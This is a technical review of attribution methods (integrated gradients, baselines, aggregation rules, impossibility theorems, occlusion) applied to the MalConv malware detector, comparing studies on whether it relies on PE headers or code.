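Curved or angular paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy all these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. If swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, and the two inputs have equal values in both the file and the baseline, they get equal attributions.

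The axioms do not determine how to divide credit between inputs that could substitute for each other. This is a particular problem for MalConv, because global max pooling keeps only the largest response from each filter and discards the others, even those almost as large.

### Dividing credit under max pooling

The simplest case has two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

The input is $(3, 2)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. One can think of $x_1$ as a filter's response to a window in the headers and $x_2$ as its response to a window in the code. On the straight path the two values are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so $x_1$ is the larger from the start. The gradient is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ all the way along, which gives

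$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 3 \times 1 = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2 \times 0 = 0$$

The attributions add up to 3, as completeness requires. Yet setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because $x_2$ is then the maximum. Other reasonable ways of dividing the credit give different answers:

| Way of dividing the credit | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (straight path) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
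| Raise $x_2$ to its full value first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average over both orders | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Set each input to zero on its own | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over every order is the Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients on a similar function, the minimum of two inputs, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Their method gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally, and they admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

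Attribution measures how the score builds up between the baseline and the file, which can differ greatly from how far the score would fall if the headers were missing. The headers can therefore have a high attribution even if the network would reach almost the same score without them.

In the real network, max pooling makes most gradients zero, as Raff, Fleshman and colleagues note when they explain their memory saving. Each of the 128 filters passes a gradient back to only one window, so at most 128 windows can have nonzero gradients at any point on the path. The window that gives a filter its largest response can change along the path, because the response is the product of a weighted sum and a gate and need not grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

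In a variation on the example, the header response climbs steadily to 2 by the middle of the path and stays there, while the code response climbs steadily to 3 by the end. The header response is larger until two-thirds of the way along, so the header receives a credit of 2. The code response is larger after that, so the code receives the remaining 1. The header therefore has twice as much credit as the code, even though the code window wins in the finished file and blanking out the header window would not change the pooled response. A map of winning windows would show only the code.

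These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown how often MalConv's filters switch windows along the path. But they illustrate that integrated gradients and a count of winning windows can disagree about the same filter in the same file, even when both are calculated correctly.

### A path between bytes

Integrated gradients are computed along a path on which the input changes gradually. Bytes are discrete, so Demetrio and colleagues ran the path through MalConv's embedding, which represents each symbol as eight numbers.

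This produces 8,388,608 attributions per file, eight for each of the 1,048,576 input positions. To get one number per byte, they averaged the eight values at each position and kept the sign. Summing them would have been more natural, because the sum is the byte's full share of the change in the score. The average is an eighth of the sum, so comparisons between bytes or regions are unaffected.

The path is a bigger problem. Halfway along it, every position in the file holds the midpoint between the vector for the padding symbol and the vector for the real byte. That midpoint will almost never match any of the 257 vectors the network has learned, so the intermediate points correspond to no real file. MalConv's gradients at these points determine the attributions, even though it was not trained on such inputs.

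This weakens the protection that implementation invariance offers. Consider two functions that only ever receive zeros and ones as real inputs:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad h(x_1, x_2) = x_1^3\, x_2$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ agree on all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. But with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients divide the credit equally under $g$, while under $h$ they give 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$. The attributions differ because the functions differ at the fractional values in between. In principle, two malware detectors could give the same score to every file and still have different attributions.

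Integrated gradients poses the same difficulty for language models, since words are also discrete symbols with learned embeddings. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients far from any real word may not represent how the model handles words. They replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words and tested it on three language models and three sets of film reviews. In one test, they removed the 20% of words with the highest attributions and measured how far the model's confidence fell. For DistilBERT on one of the datasets, it fell by 0.248 with ordinary integrated gradients and by up to 0.310 with the new paths. They report that the new method did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

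The improvement suggests that the objection is sound, though the straight path still found many of the influential words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposes another path through real words for the same reason. Demetrio and colleagues used the straight path, as did Perasso and colleagues in 2025, so it is still unclear how much a path through real byte symbols would change the results for MalConv.

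### An empty file as the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They use a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. The zero vector matches no actual word, but it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

For MalConv, Demetrio and colleagues considered two completely uniform inputs: an empty file, which the network receives as a full input of padding symbols, and a file of zero bytes. They chose the empty file because the network gave it a null response but scored the file of zeros 20% malicious. An empty file should also work for the original 2 MB MalConv. Anderson and Roth were unsure whether that version had a padding symbol, but Raff, Fleshman and colleagues describe its alphabet as the 256 byte values and an end-of-file marker.

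Completeness means that a file's attributions add up to its score minus the baseline's score. If a malicious file scores 0.98, its attributions add up to 0.98 when the baseline is the empty file, which scores 0, and to 0.78 when the baseline is the file of zeros, which scores 0.20.

The baseline also determines which bytes can receive attribution. If a byte matches the baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero, so its attribution is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this effect in photographs. With a black baseline, black pixels never count as important, even when they are part of the object the network recognised.

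The choice of baseline affects the attribution of the disputed bytes in a PE file. Most of the 58 unused bytes in a typical DOS header are zeros. With a file of zeros as the baseline, those zero bytes would get no attribution however the network used them, and neither would slack that the compiler had filled with zeros. With an empty file as the baseline, all of them can get attribution. The finding that MalConv gives weight to inert bytes therefore depends partly on the baseline. The empty file is still the better choice for this question, because a zero byte is a real input that the network can respond to, and a baseline of zeros would hide that response.

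With the empty file as the baseline, the padding after the end of a short file always gets zero attribution. MalConv's filters respond to padding as they do to any other window, so the amount of padding could in principle affect the verdict, but integrated gradients could not attribute that effect to the padding itself.

A null response is not entirely neutral. MalConv classifies a file as malicious at 0.5 or above, so a score near 0 is a confident benign verdict. The attributions therefore explain why a file scores as more malicious than an empty one. This works better for malware than for harmless files, because the attributions for a file that scores 0.02 add up to about 0.02, however large the individual positive and negative values are.

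*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for a language model: vectors of zeros, a masking symbol, a padding symbol, and the average of all the embeddings. The empty file corresponds to the padding symbol. A file of zero bytes matches none of the four, because MalConv learns a vector for the zero byte as it does for any other symbol. GradientSHAP, which Coull and Gardner applied to BBDNN, replaces the single baseline with many real files. Demetrio and colleagues published attributions using only the empty file as the baseline, so their paper does not show how much another baseline would shift the balance between headers and code.

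### The map of one malware header

Demetrio and colleagues analysed Anderson and Roth's 1 MB copy of MalConv, trained on the files behind EMBER. One of their figures maps the header of a malware sample byte by byte. Bytes shown in red pushed the score towards malicious, and those in blue pushed it towards benign.

Some bytes in the DOS header are red and others are blue. Demetrio and colleagues regard all of the header's bytes except the signature and the pointer as identical in every executable, so they expected a sensible detector to give those bytes no weight. They conclude that MalConv has learned to use features that have no bearing on whether a program is malicious.

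The map is good evidence that the score depends on these bytes when the comparison is with an empty file, but much weaker evidence of a spurious correlation. A byte that has the same value in every program can't correlate with the label, so the network can't use it to tell malware from harmless software. Such a byte can still have a large attribution because it differs from the padding symbol in the baseline.

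A toy detector makes the difference clearer. It has two features: $d$, which is 1 in every real file, and $h$, which is 1 in malware and 0 in benign files. It computes the score

$$f(d, h) = \sigma(10d + 6h - 13)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. An empty file has $d = h = 0$ and scores almost exactly 0. A benign file scores 0.05 and a malicious one 0.95, and the difference between them is entirely due to $h$. Nevertheless, in the malicious file integrated gradients give 0.60 to $d$ and only 0.36 to $h$. Even comparing the two kinds of file could mislead, because $d$ gets 0.05 in the benign file and twelve times as much in the malicious one, though its value is the same in both.

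MalConv's design makes some attribution to the DOS header almost inevitable. A filter that responds most strongly to the first window applies its weights to all 500 positions in it, including the first 64, which hold the DOS header. Training adjusts the weights only to get the total right, so it is unlikely to set those for constant bytes to exactly zero. The size of the header's attributions, and whether it differs from what other constant bytes would get, therefore matter more than the mere presence of red and blue cells there.

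MalConv may still have learned a spurious correlation. DOS headers vary somewhat, mostly with the tools that built the program, and the network could have learned this variation. Even a constant byte can be a weakness if someone changes it, and Demetrio and colleagues later tested this by editing the header. But an attribution map of one intact file can't show whether a byte helps the network distinguish malware from benign files or adds the same amount to every file's score.

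### Headers against code

Demetrio and colleagues also published a bar chart of attributions by region of the file. Each bar shows the sum of a region's signed attributions, as a percentage of the absolute values of all the regional sums added together. The comparison of headers with code is based on this chart, but they describe the result quite differently in different parts of the paper.

In the abstract, they state that MalConv learns nothing meaningful for malware detection from the data and text sections and tends to rely on the header instead. In the introduction, they write that it almost ignores those sections. But when they discuss the chart, they say that the .text section "has a large impact on the classification" and add only that the COFF and optional headers outweigh it.

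The discussion of the chart is a better guide than the abstract because it describes the actual measurement. If a large part of the network's score comes from the code section, that section can't have almost no influence on the score. The abstract may mean that whatever MalConv takes from the code is not meaningful, but a regional total can't show whether it is. Judging that would require looking at the particular instructions with high attributions, as Coull and Gardner later did for BBDNN.

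The stronger wording has nonetheless spread. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports the finding that MalConv uses header bytes and ignores bytes in other sections, but omits the large impact of the code.

The headers' lead is still striking given their size. The COFF header is 20 bytes long, and the optional header is usually 224 in a 32-bit program. In the small program that Anderson and Roth describe, the code section is almost fifteen times as large as the two together, and in most programs the ratio is far higher. Relative to size, then, MalConv's attributions are heavily concentrated in the PE headers, which fits with Raff and colleagues' counts of winning windows.

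Demetrio and colleagues take this as a further sign that the network has learned the wrong locations. The chart doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the COFF and optional headers contain facts that malware analysts also use, such as the linker version and the entry for a digital signature. Relying heavily on these headers may make a detector easy to fool, but it doesn't make the correlation spurious. The inert part of the DOS header is a clearer example of a wrong location, but they do not single it out as one of the regions that outweigh the code.

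The way they combined the attributions could also affect the order, because positive and negative values cancel when they are added. If the headers have attributions of +0.6 and −0.1 and the code has +1.0 and −0.6, the totals are +0.5 and +0.4, so the headers rank first. If the signs were ignored, the code would lead by 1.6 to 0.7. A long code section can hold more evidence in both directions than a short header, so cancellation may well have reduced its total more. Perasso and colleagues later squared the attributions before adding them, which prevents cancellation but gives a few large values extra weight.

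The figures are based on very little data. The map shows one malware sample, and the chart also appears to cover one program, since Demetrio and colleagues describe it as the attributions of every byte "of the program". They give no averages over a set of files and no map of a benign file for comparison. The 60 malware files elsewhere in the paper were used for the editing experiment. The attributions show that MalConv can give the headers more weight than the code, but not how often it does.

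These results also come from one trained copy of MalConv. In their introduction, Demetrio and colleagues caution that MalConv may learn a spurious correlation between the labels and the form of the headers, "also depending on the training data". EMBER is relatively easy to classify, which may have made this more likely. The researchers did not repeat the analysis on a copy trained on other files, which would have helped separate the data's influence from the architecture's.

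## How attribution divides between headers, code and unused space

The chart behind the 2019 claim appears to cover a single program. Perasso and colleagues, including Luca Demetrio and Fabio Roli, who had helped make that chart, later applied integrated gradients to 420 programs. On average, more than half of MalConv's attribution fell on code and about 6% on the DOS header. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that MalConv almost ignores code. It does not settle whether the headers matter more than code, because the researchers did not measure the PE headers and combined the attributions by a different rule from the one used for the 2019 chart.

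### Four regions in 420 programs

Half of the files were malware from the test set of the Speakeasy collection, 30 from each of seven types, including ransomware, keyloggers and coin miners. The other half were benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. Perasso and colleagues took MalConv and BBDNN, both already trained on EMBER, from the public library maltorch, so their BBDNN is not one of the three that Coull and Gardner trained.

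The researchers used the empty file as the baseline, as in 2019, and a path of 50 steps. This is within the range Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, but the researchers do not report checking that the attributions added up to the change in the score.

They picked three regions that should have no bearing on whether a program is harmful (the DOS header, the slack and the overlay) and one that should have the most, the code. For each file $x$, the share of region $R$ is

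$$s_R(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)^2}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$ is the attribution of byte $i$ and the lower sum covers the whole input. Dividing by the file's own total gives every file the same weight in the average. The first four columns of numbers are their averages, and the last is what those four leave over.

| Model | Files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Elsewhere |
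|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | malware | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.3273 |
| MalConv | benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.1552 |
| BBDNN | malware | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.3081 |
| BBDNN | benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.0888 |

Code has the largest measured share in every row. That share may be slightly low for packed malware, because the researchers counted the first executable section as the code. In a file packed with UPX, they could have counted the empty section UPX0 and missed the packed program in UPX1.

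Slack's share of the attribution differs most between malware and benign files. It is almost three times as high in benign files for MalConv, and more than three times as high for BBDNN. Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may focus too much on unused space. Another possible explanation is that the benign files contain more slack than the malware, since they all came from one Windows installation and Microsoft's tools may have left more in them. The paper does not give the amount of slack in either group. A high share can also come from very small attributions, because each file's shares add up to 1 however strongly the network responded.

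The zeros for the overlay are hard to interpret. The researchers say that the networks may give those bytes no relevance, but they also note that many files were too long for the input. BBDNN's 100 KB limit cut off the end of 283 files, about two-thirds of the total. MalConv's limit cut off only 100, so truncation explains much less of its result. Perhaps few of the other 320 files had an overlay. The evasion rates reported by Suciu and colleagues show that MalConv can respond to bytes at the end of a file.

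### One score for each model

Perasso and colleagues also summarise each network in a single number, which they propose as a way to choose between detectors. They subtract the shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay from the share of the code and average the result over all the files:

$$r = \bar{s}_{\text{code}} - \left(\bar{s}_{\text{DOS}} + \bar{s}_{\text{slack}} + \bar{s}_{\text{overlay}}\right)$$

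The result ranges from −1, if all attribution falls on the three uninformative regions, to 1, if all of it falls on code. The paper reports 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for BBDNN, and describes the two as largely similar.

These scores don't quite match the values calculated from the table. For MalConv, the formula gives 0.3495 on malware and 0.2328 on benign files, which average to 0.291. For BBDNN, it gives 0.4139 and 0.0492, which average to 0.232. The gap is too large to come from rounding, especially for BBDNN, and the paper does not explain it. MalConv scores higher than BBDNN in both the reported and the calculated values.

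The averages also hide a difference between benign files and malware that is much larger than the one between the networks. On benign files, BBDNN gave the DOS header and slack together almost as much weight as the code (0.431 against 0.480), but on malware it gave them about a quarter as much.

The score leaves out everything outside the four regions, so a positive score does not show that most of the relevance goes to the features that matter, although the researchers interpret it that way. A network with 20% of its attribution on code, 10% on the DOS header and slack, and 70% on icons would still score +0.10.

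They also treat any nonzero attribution in the three uninformative regions as confirming a spurious correlation. The objection to the 2019 map applies here too, since even constant bytes can receive attribution when the baseline is an empty file. Slack is less clear because its bytes are mostly zeros, but its amount and position vary between programs, and a network could learn that variation.

### What the PE headers could account for

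About 33% of MalConv's attribution on malware, and 16% on benign files, falls outside the four regions. The bytes outside them include the PE headers, initialised data, constants, icons and any executable section after the first. Perasso and colleagues also plotted MalConv's average attribution by position in the file and found peaks outside the regions they had measured. They think it very likely that the networks have learned other spurious correlations there. If the peaks are in the PE headers, though, they may reflect legitimate signs of malware, such as a missing digital signature.

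The study therefore gives no share for the PE headers, but its other figures limit how large that share could be. On malware, the PE headers could have at most 33%, the whole remainder, against 51% for the code. Including the DOS header raises the maximum for all headers to 40%. On benign files, the headers could have at most 20%, against 54% for the code. By this measure, code outweighs the headers on average, whereas in the 2019 chart the COFF and optional headers outweighed the code.

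The ceiling holds only if the regions do not overlap. Slack often lies at the end of a section, and the paper does not specify whether the padding after the code counted as slack, code or both. If all the slack also counted as code, the remainder on malware would rise to 42% and the share for code without its padding would fall to 42%, so the headers could be ahead of the code.

MalConv's windows allow a rough guess at the PE headers' share, assuming that the 372 bytes of PE headers in the first window have the same average squared attribution as the 128 bytes of DOS header and stub before them, and that the DOS region in the table includes the stub. The PE headers would then account for about 20% of the total on malware and 14% on benign files, which is most of the remainder in both cases. The network may not weight the two parts of the window equally, but the table is compatible with a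 substantial share for the PE headers.

### Total share and share per byte

A region's share depends partly on its length. The researchers list as a limitation that larger sections contribute more to the total unless the input limit cuts them short. The DOS header is tiny, so 7% is a large share for its length.

The header's 64 bytes are 0.006% of a 1 MB input, so its share of the attribution on malware is about 1,150 times its share of the bytes. However, the measured region may have been longer than 64 bytes. Perasso and colleagues group the header with the DOS stub when they describe the file format, and they label the region "DOS" in their results. If the region was a 128-byte header and stub, the factor would be about 580. It would be about 320 if the region extended to byte 232, where the PE headers usually start in files from Microsoft's linker, according to OSDev Wiki.

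Even these figures are too high for most of the files, because three-quarters of them did not fill MalConv's input. The padding after a short file has zero attribution, so counting it inflates the ratios. In a 100 KB file, a 7% share for the DOS header would be about 110 times its proportional share, or 55 times if the stub is counted as part of the header.

Squaring also inflates the contrast. A factor of 1,150 in squared attributions corresponds to a factor of about 34 in their typical size, and a factor of 55 to about 7. Attribution was still heavily concentrated in the DOS region, which Windows mostly ignores. A typical byte there probably had an attribution between 7 and 34 times as large as that of a typical byte in the rest of the file.

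The same calculation isn't possible for code because the paper does not report how long the code sections were. Code makes up 11% of the small program that Anderson and Roth describe, so a 51% share of the attribution would be almost five times its share of the file. In a program that is half code, the two shares would be almost equal.

Code can receive most of MalConv's total attribution even when the average header byte receives far more than the average code byte. The total better shows which region contributes most to the score. Attribution per byte is more relevant to security because it suggests how much an attacker might gain by changing a few bytes, although attribution alone can't show that the change would work.

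### How the rule for adding up changes the answer

Demetrio and colleagues added the signed attributions in each region before comparing the regions. Perasso and colleagues squared each attribution before adding. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same file.

Suppose a file has 1,000 header bytes, each with an attribution of +0.01 in arbitrary units. It also has 100,000 code bytes, half of them at +0.01 and half at −0.0099. The signed sums are

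$$\text{header} = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

$$\text{code} = 50{,}000 \times 0.01 - 50{,}000 \times 0.0099 = 5$$

so the header has 67% of the total. The sums of squares are 0.1 for the header and about 9.9 for the code, which leaves the header with 1%. A researcher who used the first rule would report that the network relies mainly on headers, and one who used the second would report that it hardly uses them.

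Squaring the attributions can also increase the header's share. In a second file, 10 header bytes each have an attribution of +0.1 and 10,000 code bytes each have an attribution of +0.001. The signed sums are 1 for the header and 10 for the code, so the header has 9% of the total. The sums of squares are 0.1 and 0.01, so the header has 91%.

| Rule | Header's share, first file | Header's share, second file |
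|---|---|---|
| Add the signed values | 67% | 9% |
| Add the absolute values | 1% | 9% |
| Add the squares | 1% | 91% |

The signed sum has the clearest meaning because completeness applies to it. It measures a region's net effect, so it can be close to zero for code that contains a lot of evidence in both directions. Summing absolute values counts all of that evidence. Summing squares does too, but it gives most of the weight to the largest values, and the total doesn't correspond to anything in the score.

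The choice of rule could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, since cancellation could have lowered the code's share in 2019 but not in 2025. The number of programs could also matter, because the 2019 chart seems to show one program and the 2025 table averages hundreds. Applying both rules to the same 420 files would separate these explanations, but neither paper does so.

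Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and warn that the results may change with other data or other trained networks. Their malware is reasonably varied, but it comprises only 210 files, and the table gives averages without showing how much the files vary. They also don't report how many of the 420 files the networks classified correctly. If MalConv misclassified a malware file as benign, the attributions for that file help explain the error but are little evidence of how the network detects malware.

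### The same file with another baseline

In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, including the reference a method compares the input to and the path it takes between the two. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

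The 2019 and 2025 malware studies both used an empty file as the baseline and a straight line as the path, so their disagreement must come from something else. Because they used the same baseline, neither study tests whether the other's result depends on it.

A simple detector shows how much it could. Let $h$ stand for the evidence in a file's header and $c$ for the evidence in its code, and let the score be

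$$f(h, c) = 2h + c$$

The file has $h = c = 1$. Against an empty baseline, with $h = c = 0$, the header's attribution is 2 and the code's is 1, so the header has two-thirds of the total. If the baseline is instead a harmless program with the same header but no suspicious code, so that $h = 1$ and $c = 0$, the header's attribution falls to 0 and the code has the whole total.

Both answers are correct. The first explains why the file scores higher than an empty one, and the second explains why it scores higher than an ordinary program. A claim about spurious correlations is closer to the second comparison, since it concerns how the network separates malware from benign files. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report assumptions such as the choice of comparison file along with their results.

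### The impossibility theorem

A better baseline would not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions about the model, a large class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if a feature changed slightly.

The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The paper's definition of integrated gradients allows a distribution of baselines, which gives it the same formula as the GradientSHAP attributions that Coull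 and Gardner computed for BBDNN, so the theorem is also relevant to their results.

The problem appears even with a single input. Take two models:

$$f_A(x) = \min(2x, 1), \qquad f_B(x) = x$$

The baseline is $x = 0$ and the file has $x = 1$. Both models output 0 for the baseline and 1 for the file, so completeness gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But if $x$ drops to 0.9, the output of $f_A$ stays at 1 while that of $f_B$ falls to 0.9. The attributions are equal even though only $f_B$ is sensitive to this change. A model can also be sensitive to a feature that has zero attribution. The function $f_C(x) = 4x(1-x)$ outputs 0 for both the baseline and the file, so $x$ gets zero attribution, but lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the output to 0.36.

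Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to a general test. Suppose that someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model's output depends on a feature near a particular input. The test's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence that exists. Its specificity is its guaranteed chance of reporting none where there is none. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its attributions,

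$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves equality. The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the input, and adjusts them between the input and the baseline so that their attributions match.

The theorem applies to families of models flexible enough to include such pairs, and neural networks of reasonable size generally are. It concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the family, but a trained network is only one of those models, and training may favour functions for which attributions are more informative.

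The researchers tested whether the size of a feature's attribution predicts how strongly the output varies when that feature changes. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, and used 20 test examples per dataset. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output varied unusually strongly. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting this. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

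Those experiments tested single features, such as one pixel, while the malware studies compare whole regions. Regional totals may be more reliable, although the theorem also extends to groups of features. The experiments also did not include MalConv. Still, nobody has shown that MalConv's attributions predict the effect of changing a header, so a large header share cannot replace changing the header and measuring the effect.

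Asking whether a malware detector relies on the headers usually means asking whether its verdict would change if the headers did. To answer questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature changed.

### Replies and other ways out

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the completeness and sensitivity axioms are too restrictive, because together they completely determine the attributions for some models. They keep only linearity. They define attributions for simple functions, each equal to 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build up to more complex models by addition. Different starting definitions lead to different existing methods within this common framework, so someone comparing headers with code would still have to choose one.

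Other researchers have designed methods that fall outside the theorem. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the result as a main motivation for a method whose attributions do not have to add up to the prediction. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which attributes the outputs of language models to their internal parts, uses scores that matter only relative to each other, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Such scores can rank the parts, but they could not support a statement such as "51% of the attribution falls on code". Falling outside the theorem is also no evidence that a method predicts the effect of a change, which still has to be tested by experiment.

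A third approach attributes a model's output to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that group attributions can succeed. It criticises the earlier theorem for offering no clear way forward. Bytes in a program are highly correlated, so groups seem a natural choice for malware. But both malware studies computed an attribution for each byte and grouped the results afterwards, so any error in the individual values carries over into the regional totals.

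*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that no attribution method can both always point to a change that would alter the decision and remain stable when the input changes slightly. The paper gives counterexamples for integrated gradients and SHAP.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can order all of them, reflect each model faithfully and stay the same across models that perform equally well but use different features. In PE files, for example, the Rich header, which lies before the PE headers, and the linker version in the optional header both reveal which tools built a program. One training run might produce a network that uses the first, and another an equally accurate network that uses the second. The attribution would then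 move from one header region to another. Perasso and colleagues examined one trained copy of each architecture, so their table cannot show how far the shares would shift if someone retrained MalConv.

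## What happens when parts of a file are hidden

Attribution can only suggest how a detector would respond to a change in a file, whereas occlusion makes the change and measures the result. The experimenter replaces the bytes in one region, runs the detector again and compares the two scores:

$$\Delta_R = f(x) - f(x_{R \to r})$$

Here $x$ is the original file, $R$ is the region, and $r$ is the replacement bytes. A large positive $\Delta_R$ means the malicious score depended on the region's contents. Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, contrast occlusion with activation maps, which don't show how a network would respond if the highlighted features were missing.

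The method requires only the detector's output, so it also works on commercial products whose workings are secret. It tests whether a detector needs a region, not whether that region would be enough on its own. Training networks only on headers, as in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017), tests whether headers are enough.

### A search for the most important region

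Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, used occlusion to compare two machine-learning detectors with four commercial antivirus products. They used a binary search to find the region that mattered most in each malware file, because trying every position in a 1 MB file would take about a million queries. They replaced each half of the file in turn, kept the half whose replacement lowered the malicious score more, and split that half again until the region was 2,048 bytes or less. This takes fewer than 20 queries for a 1 MB file. On average, the final region made up less than 0.5% of the file.

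They ran this search only on a byte n-gram detector and then tested the other detectors on the regions it had found. They expected some overlap, because inputs designed to fool one classifier often fool others. They compared three kinds of replacement:

- **Undirected:** random bytes in a randomly chosen region, as a control for the search.
- **Random:** random bytes in the region that the search had found.
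- **Adversarial:** bytes in that same region copied from a benign file in the machine-learning detectors' own training data.

The adversarial version should have been especially hard for the n-gram detector and MalConv, because they had been trained on those bytes with a benign label. The paper also tested whether the detectors simply treat random-looking bytes as a sign of packing, and packing as a sign of malware.

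The table gives each detector's results on unmodified files and on the same test files after Fleshman and colleagues packed them with UPX in a separate experiment. The researchers do not name the antivirus products because the licences forbid it.

| Detector | Malware detected | Benign files passed | Packed malware detected | Packed benign files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 98.7% | 92.1% | 95.0% | 74.8% |
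| MalConv | 97.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% | 68.1% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 94.3% | 60.8% | 97.0% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 99.4% | 56.5% | 99.3% |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 98.5% | 57.6% | 99.1% |
| AV4 | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 93.4% |

The paper presents the occlusion results for 40,000 malicious files as a bar chart of detection rates, and the only exact figure in the text is that 0.13% of files escaped the n-gram detector. MalConv's detection rate also barely changed with any of the three replacements. AV1 had the best rate before occlusion and the largest drop after it, while AV4 was the least affected of the antivirus products but still missed more malware than before. The products missed more files when the random bytes covered the region from the search than when they covered a random one, so the search had found a region that affected their detection. For the two machine-learning detectors, the choice of region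 made no visible difference.

Fleshman and colleagues conclude that the evidence of malice in most files is unlikely to sit in one small contiguous region. For example, malicious code in one section may need functions listed in the import table, which is elsewhere in the file. They suggest that using features spread across the whole program makes the machine-learning detectors robust.

However, the search could have missed important regions. Suppose hiding one region in the left half of a file would lower the score by 0.3, while the right half contains ten regions that would each lower it by 0.05. If the effects add up, hiding the right half lowers the score by 0.5, so the search continues in the right half and ends on a region that lowers the score by only 0.05. The search works well when the evidence is concentrated in one place, as in a traditional antivirus signature, and less well when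 it is spread out.

### How far the experiment tests MalConv

Hiding a region important to another detector rarely changed MalConv's verdict, but MalConv's own most important region could have been elsewhere. Running the search on MalConv directly would have settled this. Fleshman and colleagues didn't do so because they were modelling an attacker who could query only one detector.

The paper also does not report how many of the regions were in the headers. The search may often have ended there, since an earlier n-gram detector had relied almost entirely on the PE header. A 2 KB region at the start of a file would usually cover all the headers, so MalConv's near-immunity would then be strong evidence that it can work without them. If the regions were mostly in code or data, the experiment provides little evidence about the headers.

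MalConv's architecture also limits the effect of such a small change. A 2,048-byte region touches at most six of the model's windows, out of up to 128 that can contribute to a verdict. But many filters often select the same few windows in the headers, so hiding those windows could affect far more of the network than hiding six elsewhere.

Fleshman and colleagues also counted only changed verdicts, so a file whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.60 would still have counted as detected. MalConv wrongly flagged 9.3% of benign files in this test. A higher threshold would have reduced these false alarms but would probably have let more of the altered malware through. The files that escaped the n-gram detector tended to have scores close to the threshold before they were altered.

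The packing experiment shows why it helps to test benign files too. Packing conceals most of the original code and data. MalConv still detected 92.2% of the packed malware, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.3% to 31.9%, so the detection rate alone doesn't show that it hardly needs the hidden content. MalConv had apparently learned to treat packing as suspicious, which Fleshman and colleagues attribute to an imbalance of packed files in the training data. This counts against Raff and colleagues' earlier hope that MalConv had avoided equating packing with malware.

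### Weights for larger segments

A 2023 study, *Instance attack*, used occlusion to explain individual verdicts. It divides a file into segments, replaces segments with zeros, and fits a linear function to the detector's scores:

$$f \approx \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is intact and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight $w_j$ estimates how much the segment adds to the malicious score. This is close to LIME, but segments of 4 to 8 KB need far less computation than a million separate bytes would. However, the segments are too large to separate the DOS header from the PE headers.

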